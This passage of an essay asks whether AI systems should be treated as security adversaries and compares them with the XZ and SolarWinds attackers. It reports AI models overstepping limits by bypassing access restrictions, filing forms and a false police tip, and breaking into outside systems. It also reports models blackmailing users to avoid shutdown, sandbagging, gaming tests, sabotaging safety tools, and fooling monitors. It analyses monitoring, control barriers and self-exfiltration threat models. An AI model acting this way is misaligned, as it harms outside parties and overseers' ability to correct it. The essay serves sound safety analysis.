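But the record also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Schneier wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) that the world "got really lucky", and LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) quotes Freund as saying that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". If defenders discover one in five such backdoors, they miss an average of four for each one they find. The true share is unknown because nobody can count the backdoors that defenders miss.

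The luck may have been mostly that someone found the backdoor early. Suppose each engineer who runs the altered software has a one in 100,000 chance of tracing the slow logins to their cause. If 10,000 engineers run a test version, the chance that at least one finds the backdoor is about 10%. If a million run the finished version, someone almost certainly will, but by then the attacker can get into a large share of the world's servers. A more careful attacker might also remove the delay. Tan had already released a second version to fix errors that the first one caused.

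A skilled attacker is also more likely than an ordinary criminal to look for a route the threat model leaves out, at least when easier routes are closed. The SolarWinds attackers used both kinds of route. In January 2021 the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency said about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. The attackers had reached some of them by guessing passwords. So statistics on ordinary breaches can help the clinic decide what to fix first, but they are a poor guide to what a strong attacker would do after those fixes.

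Defenders survived partly because they could patch, rebuild or replace what they had lost, and partly because some attackers chose to do less damage than they could have. Of the 18,000 organisations that installed the altered Orion updates, the SolarWinds attackers went on to exploit about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They wanted secrets, and each further intrusion took work and increased their risk of being caught. The makers of NotPetya had also used a supplier's trusted update, but they wanted to destroy data and did so around the world.

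## Whether an AI system should be treated as an adversary

People planned the SolarWinds and NotPetya attacks, and the altered software only carried out their instructions. An AI system might itself be the attacker, or it might just be badly made.

Suppose the clinic buys an AI assistant that the vendor has trained to manage appointments and keep waiting times short. If it sometimes confuses two patients with the same surname, it is a faulty tool. If it shortens the average wait by cancelling the appointments booked furthest ahead, it is exploiting a flaw in its instructions, which AI researchers call **specification gaming**. If it has an aim the clinic would reject, behaves well while staff review its work, and pursues that aim when it expects no review, it is planning against its overseers, which is called **scheming**.

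People disagree about whether developers should think like security engineers before they have any sign that they have built a scheming system, though hardly anyone denies that such a system would be an adversary.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope thinks AI systems usually shouldn't be treated as adversaries. He wrote *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* in March 2023, when he put the chance of doom from AI at around 5%. He considers security a poor model for giving an AI good values, because usually no intelligent opponent is searching the training process for flaws. He added in the comments that the laws governing training are not "thinking back". He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that security thinking would then be appropriate, but he wants researchers to concentrate on not creating one.

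Pope draws part of his evidence from the history of AI research. He lists eleven ambitious ideas, such as letting networks edit their own weights, and says most don't work very well. One that did work uses **reinforcement learning**, a form of training that scores a system's actions and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. It became a leading way to make chatbots behave well. Pope expects future advances to be similarly compatible with existing safety methods, and to leave only "ordinary engineering challenges".

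He also expects AI systems to resemble one another, and people, more than Yudkowsky does, because developers train them in similar ways on human writing. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers instead of the network's nearly 30 million. This suggests that similar training produces similar networks, but not that those networks are safe, since they could all share the same flaw.

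Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example of training gone wrong. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat when both were scarce, and they now want a food that didn't exist then. Pope replies that people learn to want ice cream only because eating it triggers a reward, so the lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, since rewards often come from a second trained system whose exact behaviour its makers don't know. His critics think this difficulty makes security thinking necessary.

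In the comments, Pope argues that larger models have already become less prone to specification gaming. He points to a 2020 experiment by Alex Warstadt and colleagues on RoBERTa, an early language model. They gave the model example sentences that it could sort either by grammar or by a superficial clue, such as whether they contained the word "the". Versions trained on little text tended to use the superficial clue, while one trained on about 30 billion words used the grammar fairly often. But both rules fitted the examples equally well, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a loophole scores higher than the intended behaviour.

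### Search without malice

Yudkowsky argues, as he already had through his character Coral in 2017, that search matters more than malice. A process that strongly favours certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody wishes them harm.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred groups of flour beetles, choosing the groups with the fewest adults to produce the next generation. Some groups became less fertile, as an optimist might have expected, but others developed more slowly or ate more of one another. Wade had selected only for low adult numbers, and cannibalism was one way to keep them low. The experiment gives some support to both sides of the debate over treating AI as an adversary, since selection also led to the harmless solution of lower fertility.

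Some of Pope's supporters note that deleting weights at random barely harms a neural network, while changing one bit can crash an ordinary program. This is evidence that networks withstand random damage, but they do much worse when something searches for their weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program was rewarded only for winning, and it won most of its games by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, though human amateurs could easily beat the program.

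A commenter who debated Pope agreed that training raises a score and involves no intent to trick anyone. But the commenter argued that training does this by searching through possible systems, and that most scores developers might choose would produce a misaligned AI. In the commenter's view, developers therefore need security thinking when they choose the score, before any opponent exists. Pope thinks good outcomes are much easier to reach. The disagreement over lc's imagined supervillain also depended on how often training produces such a system.

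### The argument from what the checks miss

Two later posts on LessWrong try to show that training a superintelligent system creates a conflict between the system and its developers even if the system has no hostile aims. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The developers' case for safety rests on assumptions about training, for example that the data teach nothing dangerous, or that their checks would catch it if they did.
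2. If those assumptions are true and sufficient, the system is safe.
3. Training makes the system better at working out what is true.
4. If an assumption is false, a capable enough system can therefore discover this, or discover something that follows from it.
5. The discovery changes what the system does, in a way the developers don't want.
6. The developers would then be safer with a less capable system, which puts them in the same position as a defender facing an attacker.

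The weakest step in the argument is from discovering a false assumption to acting on that discovery. One commenter objected that a system might know an assumption was false and do nothing about it, or tell the developers. The commenter added that a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, so a system's intelligence may have little to do with the harm. The author replied that the assumptions that matter are about the learning system itself, such as that a system trained to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans. This reply explains why a false assumption would be serious, but not why a system that discovered it would act on that discovery.

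An example in one of the posts gives a better reason to treat an AI system as an adversary. In it, developers train a superintelligent programmer by rewarding good performance and penalising vulnerabilities. If it writes a program with a vulnerability they can't detect, they reward it in full, and training reinforces whatever produced that program.

Whether training makes flawed programs more common depends on how they score. Suppose a sound program earns 8 points. A flawed one earns 10, because leaving out a safety check makes it faster, but it earns nothing if reviewers notice the flaw. If reviewers notice a random 90% of flaws, flawed programs earn 1 point on average and training favours sound ones. If reviewers always miss one kind of flaw, programs with that flaw earn 10 points and training favours them. If that flaw doesn't make the program faster, both kinds earn 8 points and training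 favours neither.

So the argument holds for flaws that raise the score and that the checks consistently miss, even if the system doesn't know that the reviewers exist. But the posts go further and treat almost any false assumption as something a superintelligence would use against its makers.

Researchers are beginning to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a given trait more common. Qualitative arguments still dominate the debate, according to the paper, which appeared only on 3 December.

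### What training has produced so far

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stage of training for its o3 model that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. During this stage, the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls **metagaming**. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this stage had included no such tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the rise in metagaming.

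In one test, OpenAI also told the model that a high score would stop the company from releasing it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training in this version, but not in one where a low score would stop the release. The increase therefore depended on what the model had to gain or lose, as the search argument predicts.

The effect on the model's behaviour was less clear. In a test of whether the model would give a safety board an altered copy of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change. In many of the alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed about as high. Pope could cite a more favourable finding from Anthropic, which looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning. This is when a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. Biased reasoning did not become more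 common during reinforcement learning, and adding exercises designed to improve alignment reduced it.

Safety training had mixed results on o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about being monitored. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% by the time of release.

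### Unsanctioned actions on real systems

Several Claude models have also gone beyond their instructions outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a real server, submitted sensitive forms that it should not have, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that one model told the Philadelphia police it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a murder case. Claude also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

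Anthropic judged the impact minimal and these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment of those break-ins, Anthropic found both recklessness and biased reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

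Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. These incidents therefore look more like specification gaming or recklessness than scheming. That conclusion depends partly on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic calls an imperfect guide. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

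The October report describes selected examples, so it can't show how often Claude does such things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower.

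### Signs of reasoning that scheming would need

A scheming system would have to consider how training might change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), from Apollo, describe a Chinese model that occasionally does this. In some records of standard tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

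Højmark and Newman worry that a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to preserve its aims by behaving well until training ended. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They didn't observe the model resisting training, and they say only that the reasoning appeared "occasionally", without giving a rate.

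Other research suggests that specification gaming can lead to worse behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic experiment with a model trained on real coding tasks. After the model learned to cheat on the tasks, it also began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. The researchers had given it information about ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without such help. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both sides can cite this result, since rewarding cheating did create something like an adversary, and a fairly simple change to training mostly prevented it.

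Anthropic has also published case studies of AI agents that acted against their users' instructions, for example by altering records, hiding a code change or trying to steer a human colleague. These actions are closer to scheming than anything in Anthropic's account of the October cases.

### Matching the defence to the problem

If the assistant is a faulty tool, the clinic mainly needs reliability engineering. It can run the assistant on thousands of realistic bookings, count the mix-ups, and add an independent check, such as matching the patient's date of birth. The clinic still needs ordinary security against people, because someone could send the assistant an email written to mislead it.

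Specification gaming requires methods that work against search. A good score on a test that the assistant has practised on is weak evidence, since the assistant may have learned to pass without doing the job. Penalising each bad cancellation as patients complain would repeat the mistake of elspood's client, which filtered out one attack at a time. Requiring the patient's confirmation for every cancellation would be better, because it removes the loophole. Least privilege and hard barriers also help. Stan reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests, which protects outside websites whether or not the model concludes that it is in a simulation.

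lc's demand for a working demonstration suits these systems well, because a system that doesn't hide its exploits will usually repeat them. But monitors should check what the system does as well as the reasons it gives. Anthropic found that one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

A scheming assistant would be a malicious insider, so the clinic would have to assume breach. It would keep its logs and backups where the assistant couldn't reach them, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. A second copy of the same model would be a poor monitor because whatever is wrong with one copy is probably wrong with both, just as an identical second server is a poor backup.

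The clinic would also learn less from testing a scheming system. If the system failed to recognise one test in ten and always misbehaved in those, 50 tests would expose it more than 99% of the time. But if it misbehaved only when it was sure that nobody was watching, it would pass every test, however many the clinic ran. Developers already treat scheming as a residual risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, concluded that the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

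Treating every faulty tool as a schemer would waste money and staff time, and the remedies for faults and scheming sometimes conflict. If an assistant is gaming its instructions, the vendor should correct the score and retrain the assistant on the exploits that staff have found. If it is scheming, that retraining might teach it to avoid getting caught. OpenAI warns that training directly against metagaming carries this risk, and that turning each discovered case of misbehaviour into a new test may keep favouring models that reason about oversight. A vendor that can't tell which kind of system it has should therefore keep at least one detection method out of training.

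## Which limits on attackers would hold for a misaligned AI

A vendor that can't tell whether its AI assistant is scheming still needs to know how much harm a scheming one could do. For human attackers, security engineers estimate this from limits such as a thief's budget, a spy's fear of arrest, and a bank's ability to reverse transfers. A misaligned AI would share some of these limits and have a few that human attackers don't.

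The table compares today's models with a system that equals the best human experts at everything and one that far exceeds those experts. Today's models already match specialists at some tasks, such as finding software flaws, but are probably much worse at others, such as keeping a plan hidden for months. Nobody has built the other two systems, so those columns are guesses.

| Limit | What produces it in people | Today's models | Equal to the best experts | Far beyond them |
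|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Attackers pay for labour and tools | Weak while someone else pays for the computers | Weak if it can earn or steal | Probably gone |
| Skill | Experts are rare and slow to train | Weak for breaking in, real for staying hidden | Gone | Gone |
| Time | Attackers need wages and patience | Real for plans that take months | Weak | Only physical and mathematical delays remain |
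| Access | Most attackers start outside | As tight as the owner makes it | The same, but harder to enforce | Doubtful without physical barriers |
| Profit motive | Attackers want money | Doesn't apply, though most systems may have no reason to attack | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Fear of punishment | Prison, sanctions, retaliation | Unreliable | May restrain it or teach it to hide | Gone if nobody can punish it |
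| Difficulty of coordinating | Conspirators distrust and betray one another | Real, because copies don't share memories | Weak | Probably gone |
| Defender's chance to recover | Backups, courts, institutions that survive | Has held so far | Uncertain | In dispute |

### Money, skill and time

A gang pays for its members' time, but an AI system working inside a company uses chips and electricity that the company pays for. Such a system could spend $20,000 of the company's money searching for flaws, as much as Anthropic spent on its search of OpenBSD. Herley's exception for attacks that cost nothing would nearly apply, at least until someone questioned the spending. A system that escaped would have to earn or steal the money for its own computers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger from Mythos Preview, sustaining such an operation without being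 noticed was probably near or beyond that model's limits.

More capable systems might get money more easily. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could outnumber and outspend them. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations, and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to do a person's work. A year of that work takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the computing used for training could instead run about 300 million copies for a year.

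Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million copies, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He based this on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the inputs are very uncertain. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware. Karnofsky assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and his essay is about whether they could succeed.

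Skill limits human attackers because training an expert takes many years and produces only one expert. The strongest attacker RAND describes needs 1,000 specialists, which few states could assemble. Every copy of a model has the same skills, so a developer that trained one expert-level system could run 1,000 copies and pay only for the computing. Concealment is the most important skill for now. Mythos Preview could write exploits that most programmers couldn't, but Anthropic found that it struggled with subtlety, though less than earlier models.

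Human attackers also need wages, or enough motivation to keep going. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils. Software doesn't get bored, but Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly over several months. A more capable system might wait for years. Some delays would still hold because they come from physics or mathematics. Sending two terabytes through a one-megabit-per-second link takes about six months, whether the sender is a person or an AI. Searching 2¹²⁸ keys would also remain infeasible, unless the system found a flaw in the cipher that made the search unnecessary.

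### Access

Unlike the ransom gang, an AI assistant starts inside the clinic with a login. The owner decides how much the assistant can access, so in principle this limit can be as tight as the owner likes. In practice, owners loosen it because an assistant that can't open files isn't much use.

Anthropic uses Mythos Preview widely in its research, model training and security work. It doesn't let the model manage access permissions, but it concedes that it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" (restrictions on what the model can reach and do) to rule out any of the dangers it considered. A system far more capable than human experts might also persuade employees to give it more access. A physical barrier would help more than a permission setting, because someone would have to remove it in person.

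### Motive and punishment

Criminals mostly ignore targets that won't make them money. The Claude models that broke into real systems during tests were not trying to make money. Anthropic explains that in a British institute's tests, the models were trying to get a "flag", a protected piece of data in a simulated network. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to Anthropic's own operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Having nothing worth stealing wouldn't protect a clinic from a system like that.

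Almost anyone can use more money, but an AI system may have no reason to attack at all. This could be the strongest limit, but it can fail for many copies of a model at once. If one employee in 1,000 is dishonest, a company with 10,000 employees has about ten thieves, who mostly work alone. If 10,000 copies of a model share the same aims, either all of them or none of them may have a reason to attack. Real models are less uniform, because a copy's behaviour also depends on the situation it meets. Anthropic thinks a model that misbehaves only in unusual situations is more likely than one that consistently pursues a hidden goal.

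States can deter one another because they have a lot to lose. A developer can shut a model down, retrain it or delete it, but this deters only a system that cares what happens to it or to its aims. Some models act as though they care. In experiments that Anthropic describes in its case studies, models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributes this behaviour in Claude to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text, so the behaviour may be closer to imitation than to fear.

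An AI that cared about punishment could avoid it by behaving well or by not getting caught. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model could decide that discovery is too risky and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. The threat of retraining would restrain such a model, but it would also keep the people who need to fix the problem from noticing it.

### Coordination

A large conspiracy is hard to keep secret because any member can expose it. If each of 1,000 conspirators has a 0.5% chance of exposing the plot in a given year, there is a 99% chance that at least one will do so that year. Copies of one model might have the same aims and no reason to inform on each other, so adding copies might not add much risk of betrayal.

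Today's copies don't share memories, so a copy of Mythos Preview with a plan would have to pass it on in text, such as code or internal messages. Anthropic's staff and automated monitors read much of that text. Anthropic expects that if a complicated plan reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. The chance of discovery helps against attacks that take days or do reversible damage, but not much against a single quick act. More capable copies might also need to tell each other less, if they could work out the same plan separately.

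### Limits that only an AI has

A large model can run only on powerful hardware, which for now its developer or a partner cloud company usually controls. The chips are also so valuable that many Anthropic employees might notice and investigate if a model used them without permission.

METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI abilities, looked at this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but not made it robust. An AI's dependence on its developer's hardware limits it less if someone steals or publishes the weights, if chips become cheap, or if too many customers rely on the model for the developer to switch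 it off. OPM found its unauthorised systems hard to switch off for the same reason. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people to rent servers for them.

Developers also have records of what their models did, and often of the reasoning the models wrote down. Police don't have such records for burglars. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

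But one of the four happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Like the clinic's logs, these records help only if someone reads them in time. They will also become less useful if models produce more text than anyone can check, or stop writing down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could reason without revealing a hidden aim more reliably than earlier models could.

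Developers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times and wipe its memory after each run, which no employer can do with a job applicant. This makes repeated testing a powerful check as long as the model doesn't recognise the tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated tests for signs of this awareness. Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

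Some problems may also take longer to appear than a test lasts. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting it be used more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should therefore rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorization.

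Developers can retrain a model that cheats and replace every copy they run, a power nobody has over criminals. They don't have to wait for thousands of office managers to install a patch. But retraining can also make a model worse. Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of the final stages of training, so its assessment of one model doesn't automatically apply to the next. Retraining might also teach a scheming model to hide better. And Anthropic already uses Mythos Preview to generate data, so if the model were misaligned, it might pass its aims on to its successors through that data.

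All of these advantages depend on people controlling the machines. A system that took over the machines could keep itself running, alter its records, and refuse further tests and training. Because every layer of defense depends on that control, losing it would defeat them all at once.

### What a second try is worth

Victims have recovered from every AI incident described so far. The State Department processed none of Claude's visa applications, and Anthropic could tighten its tests after the break-ins. An expert-level system might make recovery much harder by targeting backups, logs and administrators, as ransomware gangs do. People disagree about whether victims could recover at all from an attack by a system far more capable than human experts.

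Suppose the clinic has a 1% chance each year of a breach that costs $4 million. Its average loss is $40,000 a year, which it could insure against, and it would survive a breach and could then fix the flaw. Now suppose humanity has a 1% chance each year of a loss it can't recover from. Its chance of avoiding that loss for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. An average yearly loss means very little here, because after the loss there are no later years to spread it over. To raise the 50-year chance to 99%, people would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

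These figures are calculated for a constant risk. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as methods improve, the chance of never suffering the loss is about 98%. If it instead doubles every year as systems become more capable, the chance of getting through even five years is about 72%. With five developers who each impose a separate, constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years falls to about 8%.

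### Who expects a second try

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that society will still have a chance to recover from AI failures. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes an AI system's abilities from its power, which is what people allow it to control. They think businesses will hand over power slowly, and only to systems that have proved reliable in less important work. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and recommend familiar security methods, including least privilege, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They would rather make society better able to absorb failures and adapt than restrict powerful AI to a few organizations.

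This argument relies mainly on access and recovery. It is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which change slowly and answer to regulators, but less so for AI companies, where Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions on Anthropic's list. Reliability in small matters is also weaker evidence about a system that might behave well to get more power.

Boaz Barak is a cryptographer at Harvard who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI. Cryptography is the part of security closest to the worst-case standard, but Barak doesn't apply that standard to AI. His *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) argues that detecting misbehaviour matters more than preventing all of it, and that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He expects AI systems that follow people's intentions to help contain it, provided they have more resources. The limit on an attacker's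 money would then still hold for the most capable systems, because rival systems would enforce it. It would fail if the rivals shared the same flaw, which is more likely if their developers trained them in similar ways.

In 2022 Barak and Benjamin Edelman also argued that less extreme systems would have limits. They expected AI to have its greatest advantage in tasks with quick feedback, such as finding a bug, and much less in long-term strategy, where the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. People using short-term AI tools could then compete with an AI that had long-term plans. Mythos Preview's record fits this so far, since it was very good at exploits and poor at sustained secrecy. But that record would also fit a model that hadn't become good at strategy yet.

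Yudkowsky and Soares say there will be no second try with superintelligence. In their view, developers can test and correct systems only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but their methods have to work after that point, on a system more capable than any they tested. This means people would learn from systems in the middle columns of the table, then risk everyone's lives on those lessons applying to the last column.

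In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took an intermediate position. He agreed that developers must succeed on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, but rejected the claim that they could learn little from earlier failures. Anthropic learned from the incidents of 2026, which gives his view some support. But the incidents don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who never claimed that models this weak could prevent their own correction.

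### How Anthropic argues that its risk is acceptable

Karnofsky later helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), one of the first formal arguments that a developer's own models were safe enough. It covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, and the April 2026 update covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned release to date, but rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision.

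Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. It then considers six things the model might do and rates each reason for thinking major harm is unlikely.

| What the model might do | Lack of motive | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose | Moderate | People check its work (moderate), monitoring (weak), training that rewards good work (weak) |
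| Sabotage selected safety research | Moderate | Monitoring (moderate), people check its work (weak) |
| Hide flaws in code for later models to use | Moderate | Monitoring (moderate), other security (moderate) |
| Poison later models' training data | Moderate | Data review and monitoring (weak), better checks in future (weak) |
| Copy itself out and run elsewhere | Moderate | Little it could achieve outside (moderate), monitoring of internal use (weak), security on the weights (weak) |
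| Run unmonitored inside Anthropic | Weak for starting, moderate for harmful use | Monitoring (weak), people noticing the use of chips (weak) |

Of the 21 ratings, 11 are moderate, 10 are weak and none is strong. Only monitoring and lack of motive appear in all six rows, and Anthropic rates monitoring as weak in four of them. Money and fear of punishment rarely appear. Security engineers would find this threat model unusual, since most start by assuming that the attacker wants to attack.

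The evidence about motive comes from tests, real use inside Anthropic and checks on training. In one check on training, Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to score each of its training exercises from 0 to 100 on whether the exercise might encourage the model to seek power. None scored above 18, and staff looked at every exercise that scored above 5, so the evidence does not depend entirely on the honesty of the model being assessed.

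Much of the remaining protection comes from recovering after an attack. Anthropic expects that catching even a small share of sabotage attempts would be enough, because staff would then search for similar attempts and could reverse most of the damage. Suppose the monitors catch 5% of harmful actions, and a plan needs 60 of them. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If a plan needs only one action to do irreversible harm, the chance is only 5%, and the alarm may come too late to prevent the harm. The 95% figure also holds only if the monitors miss actions independently, and a blind spot could hide all 60.

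Anthropic accepts that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for actions that can't be undone. Those require barriers that stop the model beforehand, and Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the barriers it used for its most autonomous internal work. It argued that the model couldn't do much lasting harm even if it copied itself outside the company's systems. That may have been true in April, but the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

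Both halves of the argument also rely on the assumption that the model is bad at hiding things. This is part of why Anthropic believes that the model would have shown harmful aims in tests and that monitors would catch harmful actions. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something harmful and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, giving a risk of 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model is much better at hiding than its developer believes, and that in this case the chance of an attempt is 20% and the chance that it succeeds is 80%. The total risk rises to about 0.9%, nine times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the shared assumption is false. Anthropic did not turn "very low" into a number, so nobody can put its rating into the 50-year calculation.

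Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including one for internal use that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It first claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and the first limitation it lists for its analysis is that they may be better at this than expected. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also adds two dangers to the earlier six: sabotage at other AI developers and interference in government decisions.

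Anthropic also claims that this list is sufficient, meaning that other dangers would need similar conditions and meet similar defences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that dealing with eight dangers shows only that Anthropic can handle dangers it has thought of, while a more advanced AI might do something unexpected. He also doubts that the monitoring is as good as Anthropic thinks, because the company did not notice that models had unintended internet access until it reviewed past tests. But he agrees that current models probably cannot hide very well, and he praises Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have kept private.

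In September, Anthropic said that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In just over a year, the risk rating has risen, even though Anthropic says its monitoring and tests have improved. Anthropic had warned in April that keeping risk low would require faster progress on safety as models became more capable.

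Outsiders have had uneven access to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers, who work for METR, did not change any conclusions. METR had much more access for a later review of a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much for people to manage. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

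Anthropic's policy also says who must accept the risk. A developer can argue that its model is safe in itself, or only that it adds little to the danger from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies partly on the second argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An independent reviewer must also examine the report if the model is capable enough and Anthropic has heavily redacted it. In April, Anthropic said its "very low" rating would hold even if every AI developer had similar models and practices. With five such developers, the 50-year calculation would have to count the risk from all of them.
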